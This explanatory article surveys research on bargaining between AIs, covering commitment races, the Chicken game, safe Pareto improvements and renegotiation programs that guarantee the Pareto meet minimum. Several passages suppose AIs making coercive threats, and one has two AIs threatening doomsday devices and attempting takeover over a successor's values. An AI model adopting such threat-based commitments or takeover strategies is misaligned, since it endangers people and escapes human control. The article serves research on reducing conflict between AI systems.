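Two AIs splitting a total of 10 could try to avoid a clash by promising to back down. Each would demand 6 unless the other had locked in an incompatible demand, in which case it would take whatever was left. But an AI might not dare to make this promise, the Center on Long-Term Risk explains, because a rival that expected it could lock in a demand for 9 and leave only 1. An AI that fears this will keep its demand unconditional, and if both do this, they clash.

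Giving in to a demand for 9 with probability just under 5/9 leaves the rival with less than 5 on average, which removes the reward for locking in that demand. This deters a rival who anticipates the policy, but it can't influence one who has already committed on the assumption that others will give way.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) objects to any policy of demanding a fair share and refusing unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni grants that such a policy works if the rival chooses the best reply to it. But the player who adopts it, fearing exploitation, hasn't chosen the best reply to the rival's policy, and the rival may be just as unwilling to adapt. A rival who thinks most players will give in to a firm demand has a reason to make one.

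The policy would avoid the problem if nearly everyone used it and agreed on what was fair. DiGiovanni doubts that even very capable AIs would all converge on it. How well a bargaining method works depends on the rival, so AIs that have dealt with different rivals may come to favour different methods. He still expects extreme demands to be unusual, because fair demands are acceptable to a wider range of rivals, but he argues that AI developers can't rely on this when the stakes are high.

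### Racing to commit

If a firm demand works best on someone who hasn't yet made one, both sides have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this pressure can lead to disaster. He considers agents who choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents are "bullies" who make threats whenever they expect to gain, and also "cowards" who give in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse for them, unless they have a reputation to protect.

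Kokotajlo illustrates the race with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do this at once, they crash. An agent can win such a race without committing first in time, as long as the other agent takes its commitment into account when choosing its own. An agent that can predict a rival's commitment may therefore submit to it before the rival has made it, which gives agents a reason to commit before thinking much about their rivals.

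Agents can end up in conflict even when they make commitments only to defend themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each decide to punish bullies severely, but one defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose they have 10 units to divide, and player 2 has no use for more than 6 of them. The Nash solution gives each player 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most each player could hope to get, which is 10 for player 1 and 6 for player 2, so it gives them 6.25 and 3.75. If player 1 uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and asks for 6.25, player 2 will consider that bullying. Player 1 will think the same of player 2 for insisting on 5, so they will punish each other severely over a difference of 1.25 units.

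Kokotajlo considers the objection that sensible agents might foresee this and think longer before committing. He replies that agents would benefit if they all waited, but each one gains by committing sooner, when it knows less. He also considers the objection that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. AIs may find it easier to make drastic commitments credible, since they can change their code, and they may have less reason to worry about their reputations. But he isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

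Another reply is that committing first gains nothing if the other player's response doesn't depend on who committed first. *Ultimatum game* argues that a proposer who faces a robot programmed to refuse anything below 9 should offer 9 with a probability of at most 55%. The robot then averages less than 5, so nobody gains by building one. This policy doesn't apply to obstacles that nobody designed to extract concessions. A farmer has no reason to turn down a poor harvest, because the field's yield doesn't depend on whether the farmer would refuse it. This reply removes the incentive to race against players known to respond in this way, but it doesn't resolve the earlier difficulty of rivals who expect someone more compliant.

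Some decision theorists suggest that agents could be *updateless*, acting on the policy they would have wanted before learning what they now know. An updateless agent doesn't have to rush into a commitment, because it can work out later what it should have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as those an agent makes because it hadn't thought of a fairer rule. But two updateless agents may each refuse to take the other's demand into account, since doing so would weaken their own position. They are then choosing simultaneously in Chicken again, and each will dare if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve.

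*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent AI could escape a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might serve the narrower purpose of stopping slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster.

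Limiting the damage from a clash may be easier than preventing one. Yudkowsky's list of successively worse bargains limits the damage if both players use it, but Macé and colleagues (2024) observe in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that he didn't prove each player would choose to use it.

DiGiovanni gives an example in which one player refuses to use Yudkowsky's procedure. An AI called Clippy expects another, called Friendly, to back down if the alternative is a damaging fight. Friendly proposes using the procedure instead of fighting. Clippy declines because it worries that if it agrees, Friendly will have less to fear from a disagreement and will demand more. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have if Clippy had declined. But to trust that promise, Clippy would need to verify what Friendly would have demanded in a situation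 that never arose.

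## The assumption that offers to renegotiate go unpunished

Clippy turned down a procedure that would have made a fight less destructive because it couldn't verify what Friendly would have demanded without the procedure. In a program game, Clippy could check by reading Friendly's code. DiGiovanni and colleagues use this ability to write programs that keep their owners' original demands but add an offer to replace a bad outcome with a better one. They argue that all players will be willing to add such an offer if they are certain that their rivals won't respond less favorably because of it.

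### How two players end up with nothing

The Scheduling Game can go wrong even though the programs can read each other. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 might submit this program, which can be called the *yielding program*:

If the other program is "always slot 1", pick slot 1. Otherwise, pick slot 2.

The yielding program gets player 2 slot 2 against any rival willing to give way, and it avoids a missed meeting with a rival who never will. But it also rewards player 1 for refusing to give way. Suppose player 1 believes player 2 will submit the yielding program with probability q and "always slot 2" otherwise. Submitting "always slot 1" then earns player 1 an average of 3q. Any other program faces slot 2 in both cases and earns at most 1, so player 1 does best to submit "always slot 1" if q is above 1/3.

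If player 2 reasons the same way about player 1, player 2 submits "always slot 2". The programs pick different slots, so both players get 0. This is a subjective equilibrium, and the beliefs behind it needn't be far-fetched. If q is 40%, each player thinks the program the other actually submitted is the more likely of the two. Readable code doesn't help them, because neither program uses the other's code.

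### Improvements that are safe whatever the players would have done

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider players who leave the bargaining to representatives and can't put probabilities on what the representatives will do. In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If both countries have armies, the payoffs are:

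| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so both commissions will arm. If neither country had an army, the payoffs would be the same as in the table, except that two competing demands would not lead to war and each country would get 1.

The countries can therefore tell their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat competing demands as if they were still worth −3. The commissions then face the payoffs in the table, so they should make the same demands as before. If those demands would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise nothing changes. Neither country has to estimate the chance of war to know that it won't end up worse off.

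Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a *safe Pareto improvement*, meaning a change to how all the players play that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would have done originally. Calling it safe requires assuming that the commissions never choose an action that is worse than another in every case, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions.

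Each country's instruction must also depend on the other's, since a country that disarmed alone would get −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a safe Pareto improvement can be a program equilibrium if the original way of playing gives each player at least their minmax payoff. In the example, each program follows the new instructions if the other program has the same text, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. The players therefore still keep to the improvement because of a threat, which any difference in the code triggers. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study improvements based on promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions.

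DiGiovanni and colleagues extend the idea to any change of programs. Suppose a rule f₁ replaces each program p₁ that player 1 might have submitted with a new program f₁(p₁), and f₂ does the same for player 2. The pair of rules is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p₁ and p₂, both players get at least as much from the new programs as from the originals, and for some p₁ and p₂, at least one player gets more.

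This definition compares both players making the change with neither making it. A player who submits a program without knowing the other's also needs to know what happens if only one of them makes it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how such a player could lose out. A rival who also makes the change might demand more because a clash is now less harmful, and a rival who doesn't might bargain harder against anyone who does. The players might also insist on different improvements and end up with none.

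### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues' *renegotiation program* combines a default program, the one the player would otherwise have submitted, with a *renegotiation function*. This function takes any outcome of the base game and returns one that is at least as good for both players, and strictly better for at least one player in at least one case. In the Scheduling Game, the function might leave every meeting as it is and turn every missed meeting into a meeting in slot 3.

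Let d₁ be the default program inside player 1's renegotiation program p₁, and let rn₁ be its renegotiation function. The program, which DiGiovanni and colleagues label Algorithm 1, does the following:

1. Check whether player 2's program p₂ is also a renegotiation program, with a default d₂ and a function rn₂.
2. If it is, work out the *default outcome* by running the two default programs on each other. Player 1's action is d₁(d₂) and player 2's is d₂(d₁).
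3. Apply both renegotiation functions to the default outcome and compare the results.
4. If the results are the same, play player 1's part in the new outcome.
5. If they differ, play player 1's part in the default outcome.
6. If p₂ is not a renegotiation program, run the default program on it and play d₁(p₂).

Suppose player 1's default program is "always slot 1", player 2's is "always slot 2", and both players' functions replace a missed meeting with slot 3. Each program detects that the other is a renegotiation program and that the defaults would miss the meeting. Because the proposals match, both programs pick slot 3 and the players get (1, 1) instead of (0, 0). If player 2's function had proposed slot 2, the programs would have picked their default slots, 1 and 2, and both players would have got 0.

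The programs don't get caught in a loop, because each runs only the two default programs and never the other's whole program. They need to recognise each other's format, and DiGiovanni and colleagues leave relaxing this requirement to later work. But a formatting mistake does less harm here than with Tennenholtz's program. A renegotiation program that doesn't recognise its counterpart falls back on its default, so the players lose the improvement but don't trigger a minmax punishment.

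If both players use the same renegotiation function, they have a safe Pareto improvement. Whatever default programs they start with, the function replaces the default outcome with one that is at least as good for both. DiGiovanni and colleagues state this as Proposition 1.

The improvement can still leave a lot of conflict. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Each can keep its demand but also propose that, if they fail to agree, both will try to take over without doomsday devices. They still fight, but with less destruction.

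Keeping the demands the same also deals with Clippy's worry, because the default in Friendly's program makes the same demand whether or not Clippy accepts the offer.

### What the players must be certain of

A player who adds an offer has changed their program, and a rival's program might respond to the change. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out with their Assumption 4, under which players are "certain that renegotiation won't be punished". It applies to any renegotiation program p₁ and any program p₂ that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit, if the two don't renegotiate with each other. This can happen because p₂ isn't a renegotiation program or because the proposals differ. In all such cases:

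- **Part 1:** p₂(p₁) = p₂(d₁). Player 2's program responds to player 1's renegotiation program exactly as it would to the default program alone.
- **Part 2:** d₁(p₂) = d₁(d₂), if p₂ is a renegotiation program and d₁ is a program that player 1 would use in a subjective equilibrium. Player 1's own default treats player 2's renegotiation program as it would treat player 2's default.

The same conditions apply to player 2, with the roles swapped. With more than two players, the programs renegotiate only if all of them propose the same outcome, and the assumption covers every rival's responses.

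DiGiovanni and colleagues make this assumption because a renegotiation program treats a rival who doesn't renegotiate the same as it would without the offer. If player 2 submits "always slot 2", player 1's program picks slot 1 with or without the offer. They find it implausible that, other things being equal, player 2 would treat two programs differently when both treat player 2 the same. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes the belief as mild and states it more weakly, as no player expecting others to bargain more aggressively because of the change.

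Part 1 restricts only player 1's beliefs about rivals who don't use renegotiation programs. If player 2 does use one and the proposals differ, Algorithm 1 makes player 2's program play d₂(d₁). That program would also play d₂(d₁) against d₁ alone, as long as d₁ is an ordinary program without an offer of its own. The two responses are therefore the same by construction, so player 1 doesn't have to assume anything about them.

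Rivals who don't renegotiate can be as harsh as they like, provided they are equally harsh with and without the offer. "Always slot 2" satisfies part 1 because it never varies. So does a program like Oesterheld's, because the offer doesn't change the action its simulation produces. Tennenholtz's program violates part 1 because adding an offer changes the text. A player who thinks there is any chance of meeting it therefore can't hold the belief that DiGiovanni and colleagues require.

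### Why adding an offer doesn't hurt

DiGiovanni and colleagues' Proposition 2 starts from any subjective equilibrium in which at least one player's program is not a renegotiation program. Each such player keeps their program as the default and adds any renegotiation function they like. If the players are certain that renegotiation won't be punished, the new programs and the old beliefs also form a subjective equilibrium.

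To prove this, let d₁ be the program player 1 was going to submit and p₁ the version of d₁ with an offer. It is enough to show that player 1 does at least as well with p₁ as with d₁ against every program p₂ that player 1 thinks possible.

If player 2 doesn't use a renegotiation program, player 1's new program runs its default and plays d₁(p₂), the same action as before. Player 2's program plays p₂(p₁), which equals p₂(d₁) by part 1 of the assumption. Neither action changes, so player 1's payoff stays the same.

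If both players use renegotiation programs but their proposals differ, the programs play the default outcome, in which player 1 takes the action d₁(d₂) and player 2 takes d₂(d₁). If player 1 had submitted d₁ without the offer, player 2's program would still have played d₂(d₁). Player 1's program would have played d₁(p₂), which equals d₁(d₂) by part 2, so player 1's payoff is again unchanged.

**Both use renegotiation programs and their proposals match.** The programs move from the default outcome to one that is at least as good for both players. By part 2, the default outcome is what player 1 would have got with d₁, so player 1 gets at least as much as before. (As worded, part 2 covers only programs that fail to agree, but the equation in it doesn't involve player 1's proposal, and the proof uses it here as well.)

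Since p₁ does at least as well as d₁ against every program that player 1 thinks possible, it also does at least as well on average. Player 1 had no better option than d₁, so player 1 has no better option than p₁ either. The same argument applies to player 2.

The proof fails without part 2. Suppose player 1's original program picks slot 2 against any renegotiation program and slot 1 against anything else. Player 2's renegotiation program has "always slot 2" as its default and proposes slot 2 after a missed meeting. With the original program, player 1 meets player 2 in slot 2 and gets 1. If player 1 adds a proposal for slot 3, the programs first check how the two defaults would play against each other. Player 1's default would pick slot 1 against "always slot 2", so they would miss each other. The proposals also differ, so player 1 gets 0.

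The proof changes player 1's program while holding player 1's beliefs about player 2 fixed. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that this requires players either to think that their own choice of program is almost no evidence of what others have chosen, or to disregard that evidence. If player 1 took their own decision to add an offer as evidence that player 2 was more likely to insist on slot 2, comparing the programs case by case would no longer show which was better.

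When player 2 doesn't renegotiate, the proof requires less than part 1 provides. It would still hold if player 2's program responded differently to the offer, as long as the new response was no worse for player 1.

### A rival who punishes the offer

The yielding program shows what happens when a rival responds worse to a program that offers to renegotiate. It picks slot 1 only if player 1's program is exactly "always slot 1". If player 1 adds an offer to meet in slot 3, player 1's program still picks slot 1, because the yielding program is not a renegotiation program. But the text of player 1's program has changed, so the yielding program now picks slot 2, and player 1's payoff falls from 3 to 0. The proof fails in its first case, which requires p₂(p₁) to equal p₂(d₁), because p₂(p₁) is slot 2 and p₂(d₁) is slot 1.

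Taken literally, the beliefs that lead the players to miscoordinate in DiGiovanni and colleagues' example violate the assumption that is supposed to help them. The example is easy to repair with a more tolerant yielding program, one that picks slot 1 against "always slot 1" and against any renegotiation program with "always slot 1" as its default. Player 1 then has the same reason to insist on slot 1 but isn't punished for offering to renegotiate.

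The table shows what player 1 gets from "always slot 1" against different rivals, with and without an offer to turn missed meetings into slot 3.

| Player 2's program | Player 1 gets without the offer | Player 1 gets with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| "Always slot 2" | 0 | 0 |
| Default "always slot 2", proposes slot 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Default "always slot 2", proposes slot 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Tolerant yielding program | 3 | 3 |
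| Original yielding program | 3 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 40% chance of facing the original yielding program and a 60% chance of facing a rival who insists on slot 2 but also proposes slot 3. Without the offer, player 1 averages 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Including the offer lowers that average to 0.6, so player 1 leaves it out. If the yielding program is instead the tolerant one, the offer raises player 1's average from 1.2 to 1.8.

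In this example, player 1 doesn't need to be certain that the offer will go unpunished. The offer gains 1 against a rival who makes the same proposal and loses 3 against the original yielding program, so player 1 gains on average if a matching proposal is more than three times as likely as punishment. A player who sees a 10% chance of punishment should add the offer if the chance of a matching proposal is above 30%. But a player who expects no matching proposals should leave it out if there is any chance of punishment.

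It makes no difference to player 1 whether player 2 meant to punish. Whoever wrote the yielding program may not have thought about renegotiation. DiGiovanni and colleagues base their assumption on what a rival would want to do, so their reasoning is weaker when a rival's program punishes by accident. Whether a rival could want to punish the offer is also open to dispute, and DiGiovanni lists the assumption among those that need further study.

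### When the offer makes no difference

Proposition 2 shows that adding an offer to renegotiate is at least as good as leaving it out, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will add one. Suppose each player believes there is a 40% chance that the other uses the tolerant yielding program and a 60% chance that the other always insists and makes no offer. Each then expects an average payoff of 1.2 with or without an offer. Both could therefore leave it out, in which case they would miss the meeting and get 0.

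DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore add the premise that if two programs have the same expected payoff, players prefer the one that renegotiates. They think this is plausible because players would rather have more opportunities to coordinate. If both players follow the premise and propose slot 3, they get (1, 1). The whole improvement in this example depends on the premise, since neither player expects to gain by making the offer.

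If a player thinks the rival might make the same proposal and certainly won't punish it, making the offer is strictly better and no tie needs breaking. The premise matters most for pessimists, who think nobody else will renegotiate. It would also fail if writing the offer even slightly reduced the player's payoff, unless the player thought agreement was likely enough to make up for the loss.

### Demands that rise because a clash costs less

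The improvement is safe compared with the programs the players start from, but players who expect to renegotiate may start from different programs. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that player 2 will submit the tolerant yielding program, and that player 2 will otherwise insist on slot 2. If nobody can renegotiate, player 1 averages 0.6 by insisting on slot 1 and gets 1 by picking slot 2, so player 1 gives way. Now suppose that an insistent player 2 would also propose slot 3 after a missed meeting. By insisting on slot 1 and making the same proposal, player 1 averages

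3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4,

which is better than giving way. If player 2 does turn out to be insistent, the players meet in slot 3 and get (1, 1). Without renegotiation they would have met in slot 2 and got (1, 3).

Proposition 2 doesn't rule this out, because it takes the default programs as given. DiGiovanni suggests that rivals might refuse to take part unless they can be sure the prospect of renegotiation hasn't raised anyone's demands. How they would define or check this is an open question.

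### Choosing the same improvement

Proposition 2 lets each player add any renegotiation function, so the two players may add offers that don't match. Suppose that after a missed meeting, player 1 proposes slot 1 and player 2 proposes slot 2. Either slot would make both players better off than missing the meeting, but because the proposals differ, both players get 0, as they would have without renegotiation. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*, where SPI stands for safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by letting each program propose a set of outcomes instead of one.

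## The minimum payoff that follows if renegotiation is not punished

When programs can accept a set of improvements instead of proposing just one, players who favour different improvements can still agree, as long as their sets overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players with suitable beliefs about punishment will choose overlapping sets. In the Scheduling Game, the overlap gives each player a payoff of at least 1.

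### Accepting a set of outcomes

Suppose player 1 expects the two default programs to miss the meeting. Player 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that player 2's program will accept any improvement, and that it will otherwise accept only outcomes that give player 1 at most 1, such as slots 2 and 3. If player 1 proposes only slot 1, player 1 averages 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Proposing only slot 3 earns 1 for certain. But player 1 could also accept slot 1 together with every outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either player. They would then meet in slot 1 if player 2's program accepts it and in slot 3 if it doesn't, so player 1 would average

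3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4.

The outcomes that both programs accept form the *agreement set*. This set may contain many outcomes, including lotteries, such as a coin toss between slots 1 and 3 that gives (2, 1) on average. The programs therefore need a *selection function*, a rule that picks one outcome from the set. The chosen outcome must be efficient within the set, meaning that no other outcome in the set is a Pareto improvement on it.

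DiGiovanni and colleagues also require the selection function to be *transitive*. If the players add only outcomes that are at least as good for both of them as the current choice, the new choice must also be at least as good for both as the current one. For example, suppose the agreement set contains (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the function picks (2, 1). If the players add (2.5, 1), the function mustn't switch to (1, 2), because that would punish player 1 for the addition. A function that picks the highest total payoff and breaks ties in player 1's favour is transitive.

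Both players must use the same selection function, but DiGiovanni and colleagues think they can reasonably be indifferent about which one. If a function breaks ties in player 1's favour, player 2 can make up for it by accepting fewer outcomes. Whatever outcome the players would reach under one function, they can reach under any other by both accepting only that outcome, so it's reasonable for them to expect the same results from every function. They still have to agree on one, but this is like agreeing on a programming language, where all that matters to them is that they use the same one.

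### Why the set must depend on the other program

Player 1 could try to guarantee a payoff of 1 by submitting a program that always accepts (1, 1) in addition to whatever else it would accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that this can backfire, with an example in which player 1 might face either of two rivals. To put numbers on their example, suppose player 1's original program accepts only outcomes that give player 2 at most 0.5. This limit is needlessly strict, but the guarantee has to work for any program that a player might otherwise submit.

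The first rival's program accepts only outcomes that give player 2 at least as much as player 1. The two programs settle on (0.5, 0.5), so if player 1 also accepts (1, 1), each player gains 0.5.

The second rival's program accepts any improvement. Without the addition, the programs settle on (1.5, 0.5), the average payoffs from a coin toss between slot 1 and missing the meeting. If player 1 also accepts (1, 1), the selection function might pick it, since neither outcome is a Pareto improvement on the other. Player 1 would then get 1 instead of 1.5.

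A player who isn't sure which rival they will face may therefore prefer to leave (1, 1) out. But player 1's program can read player 2's, so it can accept (1, 1) only against the first rival. DiGiovanni and colleagues call a program of this kind a *conditional set-valued renegotiation* program, or CSR program. It has a default program, as before, and a function that works out which outcomes to accept from the default outcome and the other program's corresponding function. The program, which they label Algorithm 2, does the following for player 1:

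1. Check whether player 2's program is also a CSR program. If it isn't, run player 1's default program on it and play the result.
2. If it is, work out the default outcome by running the two default programs on each other.
3. Work out which improvements on the default outcome each program accepts, given the other program's function.
4. If the two sets overlap, use the selection function to pick an outcome from the agreement set, and play player 1's part in it.
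5. If they don't overlap, play player 1's part in the default outcome.

Accepting a set with only one outcome is the same as making a single proposal, so CSR programs can do what the earlier renegotiation programs did. They can also reach agreement when the players' favourite improvements differ.

### The Pareto meet minimum

The *Pareto meet minimum* (PMM) is the payoff profile that gives each player the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Player 1's lowest payoff in these outcomes is 1, at slot 2, and player 2's is also 1, at slot 1, so the PMM is (1, 1).

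Slot 3 gives exactly these payoffs, but the PMM would be the same without it. The players could still average 1 each by meeting in slot 1 a quarter of the time, in slot 2 another quarter, and failing to meet the other half. The PMM is often inefficient because it combines one player's lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes with the other player's lowest.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains the idea with two nations that must divide a territory worth 100. If they fail to agree, they fight a war that leaves each with a payoff of -50. Giving the whole territory to either nation is efficient and leaves the other with 0, so each nation's lowest efficient payoff is 0 and the PMM is (0, 0). Suppose each nation offers to replace war with an outcome that gives both 0, and bargains exactly as it would have without the offer. The offers change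 nothing if the nations would have agreed on a division anyway, and give each nation 50 more if they would have fought.

If the nations replaced war with an even split, they would avoid war and still divide the territory, but a nation that refused every unfavourable demand would be sure of 50 and so would have little reason to give way. At the PMM, a nation that refuses gets 0, no more than it would get by surrendering the whole territory.

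The PMM's value depends on the game. In the demand game with 10 units, each player gets nothing in some efficient split, so the PMM is (0, 0). The players already get this when their demands clash, so guaranteeing the PMM doesn't help them. The guarantee matters most when a clash is worse for both sides than giving in completely. For example, it would rule out mutual annihilation if both sides would rather accept any demand.

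### Which outcomes each player adds

To reach the PMM, each player adds certain outcomes to the set their program accepts. Let w₁ and w₂ be the two players' PMM payoffs, and suppose the programs would otherwise produce the payoffs (a₁, a₂). Player 1's *Pareto meet projection* of this outcome contains every feasible payoff pair (x₁, x₂) for which

x₁ ≥ max(w₁, a₁) and x₂ = max(w₂, a₂).

The projection therefore raises player 2's payoff to the PMM if it was lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Player 1 can gain any feasible amount beyond that. Player 2's projection is the same with the roles reversed.

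Suppose the programs would miss the meeting and produce (0, 0). Player 1's projection then contains the points where player 1 gets at least 1 and player 2 gets exactly 1, from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Player 2's projection contains the points from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The projections share only (1, 1), so if each player adds their own projection to their set and the sets have no other point in common, the players get (1, 1). Neither player has to accept the other's favourite slot or know in advance which point the sets will share.

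The projection also solves the problem of the two rivals. Against the first rival, whose program would otherwise settle on (0.5, 0.5), player 1 adds the points from (1, 1) to (3, 1). The rival's program still rejects any outcome that favours player 1, so they agree on (1, 1). Against the second rival, whose program would otherwise settle on (1.5, 0.5), player 1 adds only the points from (1.5, 1) to (3, 1). This rival accepts any improvement, so they agree on (3, 1). Player 1 no longer risks falling from 1.5 to 1, because every added outcome gives player 1 at least as much as the one it might replace.

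DiGiovanni and colleagues call the new program the *PMP-extension* of the original, where PMP stands for Pareto meet projection. It accepts everything the original accepts, plus its owner's projection of the outcome the original would have reached against the same rival. To reach the PMM, player 1 needs to add only the point of the projection that is worst for player 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues add the rest of the projection because a player willing to accept that point will presumably also accept something better.

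### What the players must believe about punishment

Adding a projection changes a program, so player 1 must again consider how player 2's program will respond. Assumption 4, which ruled out punishment for making a single offer, doesn't cover changes to a set of accepted outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore replace it with Assumption 8, which has two parts.

Under part (i), players are certain that CSR won't be punished, meaning that a program that isn't a CSR program responds to a CSR program exactly as it would to the CSR program's default. This applies to the programs a player thinks rivals might submit and to those players themselves would use in a subjective equilibrium.

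**Part (ii)** is that players are certain that PMP-extension won't be punished. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 might submit a particular CSR program. If player 1 extends their own program, player 2's program still accepts everything it accepted before. It may also accept some or all of the points in player 1's projection, but nothing else.

In the notation of the paper, if RN₁ is the function that determines player 1's set and RN₁′ is its extended version, part (ii) says that for every default outcome d,

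RN₂(RN₁′, d) = RN₂(RN₁, d) ∪ V,

where V contains only points in player 1's projection and may be empty.

Part (ii) rules out two ways player 2's program could make player 1 regret the extension. The program could stop accepting outcomes that are good for player 1, or it could start accepting outcomes that player 1's program already accepts but that are worse for player 1 than the old agreement, and the selection function might then pick one of those. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* states the condition more simply, as a belief that rivals will respond at least as favourably to the extension as to the original.

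DiGiovanni and colleagues defend the belief by pointing out that player 1's projection never contains an outcome that is better for player 2 but worse for player 1 than the original agreement. Player 2 therefore has nothing new to gain by making player 1 worse off. This defence turned out to have a flaw, but the theorem depends only on whether players hold the belief, not on why.

The belief is harder to defend for larger additions. Suppose player 1's program accepts only outcomes that give player 2 at most 1. Player 2 can't get more than 1 from renegotiating, so player 2's program might as well accept slot 1, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3. If player 1's program also accepted (2, 2), player 2 could get 2 by refusing anything less, and player 1's payoff would fall from 3 to 2. Player 1 could reasonably fear this response, so DiGiovanni and colleagues don't assume that players will add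 outcomes beyond their projections.

As with a single offer, a small chance of punishment may not matter if player 1 is much more likely to meet a rival who accepts the added points. Under Assumption 8, player 1 is certain that there will be no punishment, so the extension is safe whatever else player 1 believes about how likely different rivals are.

### Why extending the program doesn't hurt

In Theorem 3, DiGiovanni and colleagues consider a subjective equilibrium in which at least one player gets less than their PMM payoff. They assume that the selection function is transitive, that the players can adjust outcomes continuously (for example, by using lotteries), and that the players' beliefs satisfy Assumption 8. They prove that if every player replaces their program with its PMP-extension, the new programs and the old beliefs form a subjective equilibrium in which every player gets at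 least their PMM payoff.

The proof first shows that we can treat every player as using a CSR program. A player with any other program can make it the default of a CSR program that accepts no improvements. Under part (i), the original program already treats CSR programs like their defaults, so the new program behaves in exactly the same way.

Next, compare player 1's original program with its extension against any one CSR program that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit. Both versions have the same default program, so the default outcome is the same. There are three cases:

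1. **Player 2's program accepts none of the added points.** By part (ii), it accepts the same outcomes as before. The agreement set is unchanged, and so is player 1's payoff.
2. **It accepts some of the added points, and the original programs would have agreed anyway.** By part (ii), everything in the old agreement set is still there. The only new outcomes come from player 1's projection, and they are all at least as good for both players as the old agreement. Because the selection function is transitive, the new agreement is too.
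3. **It accepts some of the added points, and the original programs would not have agreed.** By part (ii), the new agreement set contains only points from player 1's projection. All of these are at least as good for both players as the default outcome, so player 1 doesn't lose by agreeing.

Player 1 does at least as well with the extension as with the original program in every case, and therefore on average. No option was better for player 1 than the original program, so none is better than the extension.

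Without part (ii), the proof would fail in the first case. Player 2's program could ignore the added points and also stop accepting the outcome the players would have agreed on. The two sets might then not overlap, and player 1 would fall back to the default outcome.

The same reasoning shows that player 2 doesn't lose by extending their program. To show that two extended programs reach the PMM, DiGiovanni and colleagues suppose that some player still gets less than their PMM payoff. If each program accepts its owner's projection of that outcome, the agreement set contains the point where the two projections cross. This point gives each player the higher of their payoff in that outcome and their PMM payoff, so it is a Pareto improvement. The selection function would therefore not have picked the worse outcome. This last step requires both programs to project from the same outcome, as they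 do when two stubborn players start from (0, 0) in the Scheduling Game.

The argument extends to more players. Each player's projection then raises any rival below their PMM payoff to that payoff and leaves the other rivals' payoffs unchanged. The programs move only to outcomes that all of them accept.

### Indifference isn't enough

Each player *weakly* prefers the extended program, meaning they expect to do at least as well with it. Like the earlier result about single offers, this doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, because a player who expects no agreement with either program is indifferent between them.

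DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore extend their tie-breaking premise to sets by assuming that when two programs have the same expected payoff, players choose the one that accepts more outcomes. The guarantee of the PMM depends on both this premise and Assumption 8. The main claim of *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* is only that a player is weakly better off with the extension. The guarantee follows as a corollary if every indifferent player uses it.

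The argument also depends on how players break ties. A player could extend their program by adding only their own favourite outcome, and a similar proof shows that this too is at least as good as adding nothing. But if player 1 adds only (3, 1) and player 2 adds only (1, 3), their sets still have no outcome in common. DiGiovanni and colleagues give two replies. First, under the premise, a player chooses the larger of two additions with the same expected payoff, and the projection contains the player's favourite point along with others. Second, a player who has already added a favourite outcome can still apply a PMP-extension to the resulting program.

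Even if larger sets are better, players may stop adding outcomes before they reach an efficient agreement. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, a larger set is better only when the expected payoff is the same. A player who adds outcomes beyond the projection may expect rivals to respond by holding out for those outcomes, and would then expect to do worse.

### Why the guarantee stops there

Players can do better than the PMM, but Assumption 8 doesn't guarantee it. Suppose each player in the Scheduling Game is certain that the other's program will accept any improvement. Player 1 then expects to get 3, the most any program could earn, by accepting only outcomes that give player 2 at most 1. Player 2 likewise accepts only outcomes that give player 1 at most 1. The best outcome that both programs accept is (1, 1). These beliefs satisfy Assumption 8 because each player expects the other's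 program to accept the same outcomes whatever program it reads.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* suggests how a player might come to expect such a generous rival. In its example, each nation may think it is safe to offer the other's favourite outcome as the replacement for war, because it expects its own aggressive demands to succeed before the replacement is needed. If each nation expects this generosity from the other, neither has a reason to offer it.

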